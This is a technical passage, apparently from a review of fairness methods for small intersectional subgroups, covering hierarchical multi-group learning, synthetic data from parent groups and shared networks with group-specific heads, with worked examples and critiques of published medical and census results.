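Data are much scarcer in hospital datasets. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) examined predictions of death in hospital for 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The groups had between 9 and 817 patients, with a median of 45.5, and the median number of deaths was five. The AUC ranged from 54.2% to 100%, partly because many groups were tiny. In a group with a single death, a model scores 100% if it ranks that patient above the rest. The study also found that averages for ethnic groups hid substantial differences among subgroups with at least 100 patients.

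Adding more records does not reliably help such groups. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) added records from one type of hospital admission at a time to intensive-care data and measured how accuracy changed for subgroups defined by ethnicity and admission type. Across the nine comparisons for Asian patients, accuracy fell in seven, by up to 4.2 points, and rose in one, by 0.6 points. The changes did not correlate significantly with the change in the subgroup's share of the data. Admission type is not a sensitive attribute, so this is stronger evidence about small subgroups than about intersectional ones.

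### Whether borrowing hides what is distinctive

Wang and colleagues prefer borrowing information from related groups to creating synthetic records, which raises its own ethical objections. But they warn that relying too much on shared structure "can counteract the purpose of intersectionality". A model that learns about Black women from Black men and white women may miss patterns specific to Black women.

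They add that similar statistical patterns in two groups do not show that the groups are socially similar, since the patterns may have different causes. Some scholars argue that gender cannot be understood apart from race. Groups that share an attribute, such as gay men and gay women, may also have different patterns.

The General Motors case shows how borrowing data from other groups could go wrong. Suppose a company hires white women and Black men but no Black women. A model trained on its decisions about white women and Black men would wrongly predict that it also hires Black women.

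AUC can miss a milder version of the same problem. If the company ranks Black women by the same criteria as everyone else but hires them at half the rate, the borrowed model will rank them correctly and have a high AUC, but it will overestimate every Black woman's chance of being hired. A developer could lower the predictions afterwards, but would need records on Black women to know they were too high. The finding that borrowing barely reduces performance for public coverage therefore applies only to ranking.

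The experiments support the objection for travel time, where the best mix of Black men and white women still fell short. For public coverage, refusing to borrow other groups' data would probably hurt Black women if few of their records were available. Objecting to borrowed training data is also different from objecting to borrowed test data, since a developer can train on everyone and still test on Black women separately to look for harms specific to them.

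That check could easily miss a real difference between borrowed data and the subgroup's own when a developer has few records. An AUC of 65% measured on 200 Black women, half of them positive cases, has a 95% margin of error of about 7.6 points either way by a standard formula. Only one gap in the table of training groups is larger than that.

In their study of subgroup balance, Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse findings like these to avoid investing in data on marginalized groups. They add that results depend on how researchers define the groups. A model that performs equally well with any mix of white and non-white people in its training data may still be sensitive to the mix of ethnic groups within "non-white". By the same formula, reducing the margin of error on the AUC for Black women to 2 points would take about 2,900 Black women in the test set alone.

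## Using data from the larger groups that contain a subgroup

Two methods from 2024 use data from the larger groups that contain a subgroup when the subgroup has too few records to train on. One passes trained models down from larger groups to smaller ones, and the other turns the larger groups' records into new training examples.

### Passing models down a tree of groups

Deng and Hsu (2024), in *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups*, study groups that form a hierarchy, in which any two groups either share no members or one contains the other. Dividing people by race, then sex, then age produces such a hierarchy, which can be drawn as a tree with everyone at the top and the smallest groups, called leaves, at the bottom. They want one prediction rule that does nearly as well for every group in the tree as the best model for that group. The best models for different groups may conflict,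 so the rule can use different models for different people.

The simplest algorithm trains a separate model for each leaf, as in the decoupling study but without borrowed data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every group's excess error is at most:

9 × average over the group's leaves of √[ log(8*GH*/δ) / leaf size ]

Here *G* is the number of groups in the tree, *H* is the number of models in the family, and each leaf is weighted by its share of the group. The drawback is that a large group's bound depends on the size of its leaves. If 10,000 people divide evenly among 36 leaves, the bound for the whole population is six times as large as it would be if the formula used the total of 10,000.

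The tree algorithm starts from the top:

1. Train a model on everyone.
2. Visit the other groups level by level. Each group starts with the model that its parent uses.
3. Train a model on the group's own records, and compare the two models' errors on those records.
4. Give the group its own model only if the inherited model's error exceeds the new model's error by at least a margin. Otherwise keep the inherited model.

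For a group of *n* people, the margin is:

18 × √[ (2 log(*GH*) + log(8/δ)) / *n* ]

With probability at least 1 − δ, every group's excess error is at most twice its margin. This holds because each model's training error in a group is very likely to be within half a margin of its true error there. If the group's own model leads by more than the margin in training error, it therefore has a lower true error in that group. Switching to that model also lowers the average error of the larger groups that contain the group, so any guarantee they already had still holds.

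### One path through the tree

Suppose a developer has 10,000 training records, including 1,000 on Black people, of whom 60 are women. The tree has 19 groups: everyone, six racial categories, and men and women within each category. With the family of 550 models used earlier and 95% confidence, the margins are:

| Group | People | Margin in the theorem | A looser margin, 1/√*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
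| Everyone | 10,000 | No comparison needed | No comparison needed |
| Black people | 1,000 | 2.76 | 0.032 |
| Black women | 60 | 11.3 | 0.129 |

The theorem's margin is at least 1 for groups of up to about 7,600 members. Two error rates cannot differ by more than 1, so the algorithm uses the model for everyone throughout, regardless of the data.

As an example with the looser margin, suppose the model for everyone is wrong about 240 of the 1,000 Black people, and a model trained on Black people is wrong about 190. The lead of 5 points exceeds the margin of 3.2 points, so Black people get their own model. Now suppose the model for Black people is wrong about 15 of the 60 Black women, and a model trained only on Black women is wrong about nine. The lead is 10 points and the margin is 12.9, so Black women keep the model for Black people. They would get their own model if it made seven errors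 or fewer.

Like the score that guides Ustun and colleagues' tree, the looser margin can easily let a useless model pass, because the comparison uses the new model's own training records. A linear model with 30 precisely measured features can perfectly fit 60 outcomes decided by coin flips about 60% of the time. When it does, the inherited model would still get about half of the outcomes wrong, so the useless new model would lead by about 50 percentage points and pass. The theorem's margin is much larger partly because it allows for this kind of overfitting.

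Neither guarantee shows that other groups' records help Black women. For the 60 women, the bound is 4.4 with separate models and 22.6 with the tree, and both are meaningless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Both bounds depend on the group's own 60 records, because the theory does not assume that groups resemble each other. With these constants, the tree has the better bound only for groups that divide into more than about 26 equal leaves. The tree helps a small subgroup in practice because it keeps a model trained on many people unless there is strong evidence against that model.

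The method also has to use either a model trained on Black women's records alone or one trained on all Black people's records, of which theirs are 6%. The decoupling study could instead give records from outside the group a partial weight. Each group inherits from only one parent, so in a tree that divides people by race first, Black women can never inherit a model trained on all women. However, Deng and Hsu found similar results for every order of attributes they tried.

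### Results on twelve census datasets

Deng and Hsu tested the tree on 12 US census datasets. Nine covered California, Florida and New York, with one dataset per state for each of three tasks: predicting employment, income above $50,000 and public health insurance. The other three combined data from 18 states. In the single-state datasets, race, sex and age formed 54 groups, and race, sex and education formed 66. The combined datasets had up to 450 groups. The California employment data included 18,831 Black people, while the Florida income data included only 267 Native people, an average of about 45 per leaf when divided by sex and age.

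The researchers compared the tree with a pooled model, with a separate model for each group, and with Prepend, an older algorithm that builds an ordered list of group models. They used six kinds of model, from logistic regression to large ensembles of decision trees, and repeated each test over ten random splits. The tree did about as well as the better of the pooled and separate models, or improved on it, and it matched or beat Prepend on almost all groups. Simple models gained the most and large ensembles gained little, which fits the earlier finding that separate models add less when the shared model is richer.

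The models that the tree chose differed by task. For the 36 leaves defined by race, sex and age in California, with logistic regression, they were:

| Task | Model for everyone | Model for a larger group, such as a race | Leaf's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 8 leaves | 2 leaves | 26 leaves |
| Income | 16 leaves | 10 leaves | 10 leaves |

When predicting income, the tree kept the model trained on everyone for all six Black subgroups. When predicting employment, it gave separate models to Black women in each of the three age bands but not to Black men aged 35 and over. The income result agrees with the earlier census experiment, in which other groups' records were as useful for Black women as their own. Prepend gave five of the six Black subgroups their own income models and was less accurate than the tree on many groups, probably because those models overfitted.

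Some groups with only a few hundred people got their own models, which the theorem's margin would never allow, so the experiments must have used a smaller margin. They support the tree as a practical method but don't test its guarantee. The Black leaves in the income data averaged more than 1,400 people, far more than the 60 in the example above.

### Later theory for overlapping groups

Two 2026 papers drop the requirement that groups form a tree. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that for each group, some model in the family makes perfect predictions. Quadrupling a group's records then cuts its error bound to about a quarter, rather than half. But the direct way of finding a rule that achieves this bound is computationally intractable, and perfect predictions are unlikely for outcomes such as income, because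 people with identical records can have different incomes.

Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, does not need perfect models. The method covers every combination of attributes at once, so Black women count as members of both parent groups. With race and sex, each person belongs to four groups: everyone, their race, their sex and the combination. The number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of this number. For groups that make up at least a share γ of the population, it is of the order of:

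(*D* + log *k*) / (γε²)

As before, *D* is the VC dimension and ε is the permitted excess error, but *k* is now the number of groups per person. With Black women at 0.6% of the population, the formula gives about 540,000 records for a linear model with 30 features and an excess error of 0.1. About 3,200 of those records would describe Black women. Constants and further logarithmic factors would change the total. Training a model for Black women alone would take a similar number of their records, so in the worst case even this method, which comes close to the theoretical limit, cannot replace a subgroup's own data.

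### Generating examples from parent groups

If a subgroup has too few records, a developer can also try to generate more. In *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2024) create artificial examples for a small subgroup from the data of its parents, the groups defined by all but one of its attributes. African American men under 45, for example, have three parents: African American men, men under 45, and African Americans under 45.

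The method works on vectors, which are lists of numbers that an existing neural network produces from each text or image. To generate a positive case for a subgroup, it draws one positive case from each parent and combines them. There are two versions of the combination:

- **One weight per parent:** new example = λ₁ × (example from parent 1) + λ₂ × (example from parent 2) + …
- **One weight per feature:** add the parents' examples together, then multiply each number in the result by its own weight.

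Suppose a Black person's vector is (2, 0) and a woman's is (4, 6). Multiplying each vector by 0.5 and adding the results gives (3, 3) as the new example for Black women. If the weights apply to the features instead, with 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on the second, the sum of the two original vectors, (6, 6), becomes (3.6, 2.4).

The algorithm learns the weights by comparing batches of generated and real examples. Its measure, maximum mean discrepancy, is small when examples are as similar to those in the other batch as to those in their own. Training minimizes the sum of the generated examples' discrepancies with real examples from the subgroup and from each parent group. Including the parent groups made the generated examples more varied. All subgroups share the same weights, which limits overfitting, but positive and negative examples have separate weights. A classifier then trains on real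 and generated examples, with equal numbers from every subgroup.

Maheshwari and colleagues tested the method on four datasets:

- **Hate speech:** about 32,000 tweets, with the race, age, gender and country of their authors.
- **Faces:** 202,599 celebrity photos, in which the task is to detect a smile. The attributes are sex, youth, pale skin and attractiveness.
- **Numeracy and anxiety:** two tasks based on 8,502 written responses, with attributes that include gender, race and age.

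In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases, and the false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the model labels positive. The best-off subgroup has the lowest false positive rate and the worst-off has the highest. Each cell shows the percentage for ordinary training, then for training with generated data.

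| Dataset | Balanced accuracy | Best-off subgroup's false positives | Worst-off subgroup's false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 81 → 81 | 18 → 6 | 46 → 36 |
| Faces | 81 → 76 | 6 → 2 | 34 → 21 |
| Numeracy | 70 → 69 | 21 → 14 | 46 → 39 |
| Anxiety | 63 → 60 | 25 → 13 | 51 → 35 |

False positives fell for both subgroups on every dataset, but a model can do that by predicting the positive class less often. On the tweets, balanced accuracy stayed the same, so if the overall false positive rate fell by about 10 points, the share of hateful tweets that the model caught must have fallen by about as much. On the faces, if false positives fell overall, the share of smiles that the model missed must have risen by at least 10 points. The paper reports only the two extremes, so it is unclear whether the smallest subgroups gained. The subgroups were not tiny either, as African American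 men under 45 accounted for 3,277 tweets.

The paper's main fairness score is hard to interpret. It is the average of the worst-off subgroup's false positive rate and the ratio of the best-off subgroup's rate to the worst-off subgroup's rate. Lower is better, so the score improves when the best-off subgroup's rate falls, even if the other rate stays the same. On the tweets, the score fell from 0.46 to 0.27 although the gap between the two rates grew from 28 to 30 points.

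### Leveling down

The odd score is meant to avoid rewarding leveling down, where a gap between groups closes because the better-off group gets worse. In the earlier example, a fairness score improved when one group's error rate rose from 10% to 30%.

Maheshwari and colleagues' results include a real case of leveling down. On the face images, an existing method that adjusts training according to how fairly the model treats each group narrowed the gap in false positive rates from 28 to 25 points because the best-off subgroup's rate rose from 6% to 10%. The worst-off subgroup's rate rose from 34% to 35%, a change within the variation between runs. The model trained on generated data did not level down on false positives, the only measure the researchers checked. A subgroup can also become worse off if the model detects a smaller share of its positive cases.

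*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that leveling down is common because many fairness measures consider only the differences between groups. The philosophical objection to leveling down is that reducing inequality is not desirable if the only way to do it is to make some people worse off. One remedy in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) is to combine equality with a baseline for each group, based on how the group would fare without a fairness requirement. The rationality condition from Ustun and colleagues similarly requires that no group do worse than it would under the pooled model.

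Leveling down can also follow from a legal settlement. Meta agreed to reduce differences between the people eligible for certain ads and those who see them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's system reduced these differences but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The compliance measures did not require Meta to keep the total number of viewers the same.

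### Do the parents matter?

The main objection to generating a subgroup's data from its parent groups is that they cannot supply a pattern found only in the subgroup. The earlier census experiment suggested that Black women's travel times have such a pattern. The shared weights make this worse, because weights that produced something distinctive for Black women would also change the examples generated for every other subgroup.

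The subgroup's real records stay in the training data, which partly answers this objection. With 60 real and 1,000 generated examples, however, the real ones are a small minority. The tree algorithm can give a subgroup with a distinctive pattern its own model, but only if there are enough records to show the pattern.

An experiment by Maheshwari and colleagues suggests that little of the gain depends on using a subgroup's own parent groups. They generated examples from groups that shared no members with the target, such as the parents of African American women over 45 when the target was white men under 45. On the tweets, the fairness score improved from 0.46 with ordinary training to 0.29 with these unrelated groups and 0.27 with the true parents. On the anxiety data, it improved from 0.52 to 0.40 and 0.39. Unrelated groups therefore gave about nine tenths of the improvement from true parents.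 On the face images, true parents did better than unrelated groups as the number of attributes increased, which is some evidence that they matter more for finer subgroups.

Part of the gain may come from giving small groups more weight. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) analyzes a group-blind model for two groups defined by one attribute. Suppose 40% of group A and 20% of group B are positive cases, and a developer adds perfect synthetic positive cases to B until the shares match. Where all the nearby positive cases belong to B, the odds of a positive outcome rise by a factor of 2.67, so a predicted probability of 30% becomes 53%. The model then finds more of B's positive cases but also makes more false positives in B. An imperfect generator adds its own errors. Ma and colleagues found that exact balancing is not always best, and they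 choose how much data to add by testing on real records.

### Later evidence on generated data

Newer image generators can produce examples for a specified subgroup directly. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) generated 40,000 chest scans, divided equally among 20 combinations of sex, age band and COVID-19 status. They scored classifiers on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

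| Training data | Average over 10 subgroups | Worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real images | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 500 real and 40,000 generated images, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 generated images, then 585 real ones | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The results depended on the order of training. When the researchers mixed real and generated images, the generated ones outnumbered the real ones 80 to 1 and the generator's errors dominated. Training on generated images first let the few real ones correct the model afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues say this reduces the real data needed a hundredfold, but the generator was trained on 62,829 real images. Those images also appear to have served as the test set, which would favor the models trained on generated data.

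Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), training first on synthetic X-rays improved predictions for all eight combinations of sex and age on four datasets, but on one of them the gap between the best and worst combinations of sex and race stayed at 14.9 points. In *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (2024), a simple generator based on decision trees improved fairness across sex and race on the Adult census data without reducing accuracy. Those data include fewer than 200 high-earning women who were not white. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular method that creates new points between existing ones, concludes that the method's effect on fairness between demographic groups is still unsettled.

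*Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) argues that developers need held-out real records to detect bad synthetic examples. The paper is about rare outcomes, but rare subgroups have the same problem because they have few records to hold out.

### Ethical objections to synthetic people

Generated data would still raise some objections even if it improved every prediction. In the census study, Wang and colleagues warn that artificial faces of underrepresented people can feel similar to blackface, the racist practice of performing as a caricature of a Black person. They leave open whether such images would be acceptable if only a model processed them. But collecting more real photos can invade people's privacy or exploit them.

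The parent-group method avoids part of this concern because it combines vectors and produces no pictures. Wang and colleagues say there is no clear intuition about what would be wrong with artificial points in an abstract feature space. But the vectors still represent people, and the method treats a Black woman as a blend of a Black person and a woman, which is close to what Crenshaw objected to.

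In *Real Risks of Fake Data*, Whitney and Norman (2024) raise two further concerns, drawing on an evaluation of facial recognition that used synthetic faces. The first is diversity-washing, in which a dataset looks more representative without becoming so. Diversity in real faces often reflects cultural practices that a generator may reproduce only superficially, and the apparent improvement can help legitimize a harmful technology. The second is consent. US regulators have made companies delete models trained on improperly collected data, and synthetic data can obscure whose photos were used to build a model. Whitney and Norman accept synthetic data when the people in the original data properly consented to its use.

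Synthetic data may also put the small subgroups it is meant to help at greater privacy risk. According to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), privacy attacks on synthetic data work best where the generator has overfitted, which happens more often for underrepresented subgroups.

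## Shared features with group-specific outputs: spinal surgery and medical images

Generating records is one way to make up for the data that a small subgroup lacks. Another is to reduce how much a model must learn from that subgroup's data alone. A network with a shared representation learns its features from everyone's records, so only the subgroup's output head has to be learned from the subgroup's own records.

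### One training step

A network trains on small batches of records, and each batch can include people from every group. For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. The shared layers turn each person's record into a list of features.
2. Each person's features go to the head for that person's group, which makes a prediction.
3. The algorithm calculates a loss for each prediction, which is larger the further the prediction is from the truth.
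4. It adjusts each head to reduce the loss on that group's records.
5. It adjusts the shared layers to reduce the total loss on the whole batch.

With *f* for the shared layers, *h*ₐ for the head of group *a*, and η for the size of each step, the two kinds of adjustment are:

- head: *h*ₐ ← *h*ₐ − η × gradient of the loss summed over group *a*'s records
- shared layers: *f* ← *f* − η × gradient of the loss summed over all records

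The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the algorithm moves the other way.

If a training batch contains 256 patients and two are Black women, only those two records update the output head for Black women, but all 256 update the shared layers. A later prediction for a Black woman uses both the head and the shared layers, so it also draws on data from the 254 patients outside her subgroup.

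### Counting parameters for 12 groups

*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* used ResNet-18, an 18-layer network for recognizing images. Its shared layers have about 11.2 million parameters and condense each image into 512 features. A head that scores two classes, such as benign and malignant, needs one weight per feature and one constant for each class, which makes 2 × 512 + 2, or 1,026 parameters. For 12 groups, the designs compare as follows:

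| Design | Parameters fitted to everyone's data | Parameters fitted to one group's data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 11.2 million | 0 | 11.2 million |
| Shared layers with 12 heads | 11.2 million | 1,026 | 11.2 million, including 12,312 in the heads |
| 12 separate networks | 0 | 11.2 million | 134 million |

A head therefore has about 11,000 times fewer parameters to estimate from each group's data than a separate network does. It can still overfit. Its prediction depends only on the difference between the two class scores, so 513 of its 1,026 parameters would be enough, but a subgroup of 100 people has fewer than 513 records.

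### How sharing lowers the data requirement

*Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) gives a bound on the error of such a network. The paper deals with systems that change over time, and each system plays the role that a group plays here. With *K* groups of *n* records each and *d* features, the main terms are, leaving out constants:

- for the shared layers: complexity of the network / √(*nK*)
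- for the heads: √(*d*/*n*)

For a network trained on one group alone, the first term is complexity / √*n*, which is typically the largest part of the error. Sharing across 12 equal groups divides this term by √12, or about 3.5, as would collecting 12 times as much data.

Records from other groups do not reduce the head's term in the bound. For a subgroup of 100 people, the term is about 2.3 with 512 features and 0.57 with 32. The formula omits constants, so these values are meaningful only relative to each other. A head on 512 features needs 16 times as many people as one on 32 features to reach the same value. The bound also assumes that every group has the same number of records, but real subgroups differ in size.

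A developer who has already trained a network may want to know whether its features will work for a new subgroup. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (Wang, Zhang and Vinayak, 2025) studies a similar problem, in which prediction tasks arrive one at a time. For each new task, the algorithm trains a head on the existing features, using a small sample whose size depends on the complexity of the head, not the whole network. If the head's error is close enough to the lowest possible error, the algorithm keeps the features. If not, it collects more records and relearns the features from all the stored tasks that failed the same check.

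The guarantee assumes that one set of features suits every task and that the developer knows the lowest possible error for each task. Without that knowledge, a high error for a new subgroup could mean that the features miss something important or that the subgroup's outcomes are hard to predict. The researchers prove that, for linear models with noisy outcomes, no test can reliably tell these two apart unless the number of records is at least on the order of the square root of the number of raw inputs.

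### How a majority shapes the shared features

The two Black women in the batch of 256 make up less than 1% of the records used to update the shared layers. As a simplified example of the possible effect, suppose there are two unrelated signals with the same spread. The outcome equals the first signal in group A, which makes up 95% of the data, and the second signal in group B. The shared layers can pass only one number to the heads, which can be either signal or a blend of the two.

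If they pass A's signal, A's head predicts perfectly and B's head can only predict B's average for everyone. Blending the two signals raises A's squared error per person by as much as it lowers B's, so the total error rises because A has more people. The shared feature with the lowest total error therefore ignores B's signal, even if A makes up only 51% of the data. Giving B its own head does not help, because that head never receives B's signal.

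Weighting the records so that both groups count equally makes every blend equally good in total, so improving the results for one group still worsens them for the other. This conflict disappears only if the shared layers can pass two numbers to each head. But every extra feature adds a weight to each head, and small groups have the least data for estimating those weights.

Real networks usually pass on many features, so they have room for a minority's signals, but they may learn those signals late or not at all. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) analyze training with a majority and a minority that differ in size and in how much their data vary. They find that a model trained on everyone can end up very close to one that has learned only the majority's traits, and they prove a lower bound on the extra training needed to get beyond that point.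 Developers often stop training early to avoid overfitting, so they could stop before the model learns the minority's features.

### Patient groups in intensive care

An early test of the design used clinical groups instead of demographic ones. In *Learning Tasks for Multitask Learning*, Suresh, Gong and Guttag (2018) predicted deaths in hospital from the first 24 hours of intensive-care data on 32,686 patients. They also counted patients as positive cases if their notes recorded a decision against resuscitation or for comfort care only. An algorithm sorted the patients into three groups by their vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. All patients' data passed through one shared network layer, and each group had its own final layers, trained only on that group's losses.

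| Group | Patients | Positive cases | AUC, pooled model | AUC, one head per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,862 | 404 | 80.3 | 81.9 |
| 1 | 6,434 | 107 | 81.1 | 82.9 |
| 2 | 14,390 | 1,786 | 81.4 | 82.1 |

Entirely separate models were significantly worse in every case, although even the smallest group had thousands of patients. Group 1 is the closest to an intersectional subgroup because it had so few positive cases. Only about 75 of them were left for training, but giving the group its own output head still raised the AUC by almost two points. The size of that gain is uncertain because the test set would have held only about 21 of the group's positive cases.

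Heads did not help when the researchers used 48 hours of data to predict later deaths. With groups learned from the data, the average AUC across groups was 83.3% with heads and 83.4% without. With groups defined by the hospital unit that first admitted the patient, heads raised the average from 84.2% to 85.7% at 24 hours but lowered it from 85.9% to 83.9% at 48 hours. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the admitting unit becomes less informative about a patient as the stay goes on. A grouping that helps one prediction can therefore harm another, even with the same hospital and network.

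### Spinal surgery

Later work applied the design to demographic groups. In *Developing Fairness-Aware Task Decomposition to Improve Equity in Post-Spinal Fusion Complication Prediction*, Yuan, Zhong and colleagues (2025) predicted complications after spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae. The outcome had four levels: zero, one, two, and three or more complications. The data covered 2,059 patients with scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, with 6,463 features per patient.

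Their system, FAIR-MTL, forms its groups in two steps. A small network condenses each patient's age and gender into a short list of numbers. Then k-means, a standard clustering method, divides the patients into a chosen number of groups. It repeatedly assigns each patient to the nearest group center and moves each center to the average of its members. The paper's diagram shows two groups. Each patient's record passes through the shared layers and then through the head for that patient's group.

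FAIR-MTL forms its groups directly from age and gender, so it is not group-blind in the sense used earlier, although the paper describes this approach as avoiding explicit sensitive attributes during training. Like the groups that Cai and colleagues learned, its clusters may not match any combination of attributes that a fairness check would use.

The loss weights each record in inverse proportion to the size of its group. With groups of 1,500 and 100, a record from the smaller group counts 15 times as much, so the two groups have equal influence on the shared layers. Random quirks in the smaller group's data also count 15 times as much. A penalty on large weights in the heads is meant to limit overfitting.

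If the network takes all 6,463 features as input, its shared layers have about 17 million parameters, or roughly 10,000 per patient in the training data. These layers output 32 derived features. A linear head that scored four severity levels from these features would need only 132 parameters, although FAIR-MTL's heads are somewhat larger.

### What each part of FAIR-MTL contributes

Yuan and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time, and the table shows the results as percentages. The parity gap is how much the share of patients who receive a given prediction differs between groups. The odds gap is that difference among patients with the same true outcome. Both gaps are averaged over the four severity levels, and smaller is better.

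| Version | Accuracy | AUC | Parity gap, age | Odds gap, age | Parity gap, gender | Odds gap, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 75 | 85 | 5.6 | 14.8 | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| No weighting by group size | 70 | 81 | 8.9 | 39.7 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| No shared layers | 72 | 80 | 2.91 | 9.37 | 2.91 | 9.37 |
| No group heads | 77 | 89 | 14.5 | 44.4 | 6.6 | 13.8 |

Removing the shared layers lowered accuracy by three points and AUC by five, which fits the argument that sharing makes up for small sample sizes. The version without group heads, an ordinary pooled network, predicted best overall, but its gaps between age groups were about three times as large as the full model's.

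The row without shared layers is unreliable because its age gaps match its gender gaps to the last digit. Such a match is very unlikely for two attributes that divide the patients differently, so one pair of numbers is probably a copying error. The paper concludes that removing any part of the model widens the gaps, but three of the four gaps without shared layers are clearly smaller than the full model's, and the fourth is about the same. Removing the weighting also narrowed both gender gaps.

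The differences in accuracy are also small for a test set of 420 patients. The 95% interval for the full model's accuracy, 70% to 79%, includes the accuracy of all the other versions. The main evidence for sharing is the AUC results, and the main evidence for group heads is the age gaps.

Those age gaps narrowed largely because predictions got worse for the better-served groups. The table compares the pooled network with FAIR-MTL.

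| Group | Accuracy, pooled network | Accuracy, FAIR-MTL |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| Men | 83.2 | 74.5 |
| Aged 0–18 | 79.1 | 75.0 |
| Aged 19–35 | 85.0 | 76.5 |
| Aged 36–50 | 75.4 | 74.2 |
| Aged 51 and over | 76.3 | 74.4 |

Women gained 1.4 points and men lost 8.7. All four age groups did worse, including the one for which the pooled network performed worst. This is leveling down, and FAIR-MTL would fail the rationality condition for men and for every age group.

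Some of the losses could be due to chance. The other models' scores for the youngest patients are all multiples of 1/43, which suggests that the test set had about 43 such patients, so one patient changes the score by more than two percentage points. Yuan and colleagues scored sex and age separately. Splitting the 43 by sex would have left around 20 in each subgroup.

The results were better on a second dataset, from South Korea, where the task was to predict death after surgery. FAIR-MTL's AUC was 89.0%, compared with 86.9% for the pooled network, and it was higher for both sexes and all four age groups. The largest gain in AUC was for patients aged 75 and over, from 81.2% to 86.7%. The youngest group's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 90.6%, though accuracy can mislead when few patients die. Men reportedly outnumber women by 5.3 to 1 in these data, but FAIR-MTL's overall accuracy is closer to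 its accuracy for women than to its accuracy for men, which would require more women than men in the test set.

### Medical images

The 2025 study of medical images tested heads on shared features under more varied conditions. It used three sets of images:

- **Ham10000:** photographs of skin lesions, which the model classifies as benign or malignant.
- **MIMIC-CXR:** 51,450 chest X-rays, which the model classifies by whether they show any abnormality.
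- **Harvard-GF:** eye scans from 3,300 patients, which the model uses to detect glaucoma. The dataset has equal numbers of Asian, Black and white patients and nearly equal numbers of men and women.

The researchers trained one ResNet-18 on data from all groups, then trained a separate linear head for each group on the features it had learned. They compared this with their own method, FairSDE. The table gives each model's worst-group AUC, averaged over three runs.

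| Images | Attribute | Pooled model | One head per group | FairSDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Age | 75.1 | 73.7 | 76.0 |
| Skin | Gender | 82.8 | 82.2 | 83.5 |
| Chest | Gender | 81.5 | 81.6 | 81.9 |
| Chest | Race | 81.7 | 81.9 | 82.2 |
| Eye | Gender | 80.5 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
| Eye | Race | 78.1 | 80.4 | 78.6 |

Plain heads helped a lot on the eye scans, made almost no difference on the X-rays and hurt performance on the skin images. The researchers attribute this to how balanced the groups are. In the eye data, the racial groups have about the same number of records, so every head has enough to learn from. In the skin data, they argue, the groups are unequal in size and the heads cannot capture what is specific to each.

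The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the eye and skin data also differ in disease, type of image and size. Nobody tested whether the advantage disappears when records from one racial group are removed from the balanced eye data. The eye dataset has only 2,100 training images, or about 700 per racial group, so group-specific heads can work with hundreds of records per group, at least when the groups are equal in size.

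Because the heads were added after the pooled model had finished training, they did not influence the features, as they would have in the joint training described earlier. The comparison also lacks a version with a single new head for all groups on the same features, so some of the gain on the eye scans could come from retraining the last layer rather than from giving each group its own.

### How FairSDE keeps groups apart

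FairSDE also trains a single ResNet-18 on everyone, with one linear head per group. The paper calls the results group-specific representations, but the groups do not have networks of their own. Training instead pushes the shared layers to place different groups in different regions of the feature space. The loss has three additions:

- A small extra network guesses each person's group from the features, and training favors features that make the guess easy.
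- Each combination of group and diagnosis, such as older patients with malignant lesions, has a center that stands for its typical member. Training pulls each image's features towards the matching center.
- Training pushes each image away from the centers of other groups and diagnoses, and pulls it towards another image with the same group and diagnosis.

All three additions and the prediction loss from every group adjust the shared layers. Each head still learns only from its own group's prediction loss.

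A common approach to fairness does the opposite and trains a network to hide group membership. One such method in the study narrowed the AUC gap between men and women on the skin images from 2.8 points to 1.7, but overall AUC fell slightly. Another method reduced the gap to 0.75 points, but the worse-off group's AUC fell by a point.

Keeping groups apart has a drawback for very small subgroups. Twelve groups and two diagnoses require 24 centers, and a subgroup with four positive training cases would have a center based on only four images. Alloula and colleagues found that groups depend more on their own data when a model's features place them further apart. FairSDE deliberately separates groups, so it could make a small subgroup more dependent on its own few records.

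### Falling back on the pooled model

The researchers acknowledge that a head may overfit when its group has little data. FairSDE therefore keeps the pooled model as an alternative and uses validation data to choose between the two for each group. The greedy rule gives each group whichever model scores higher. The other rule solves a small optimization problem to find the combination of models with the smallest gap between groups and high overall accuracy, provided that no group does worse than with the pooled model. This rule enforces the rationality condition but not envy-freeness.

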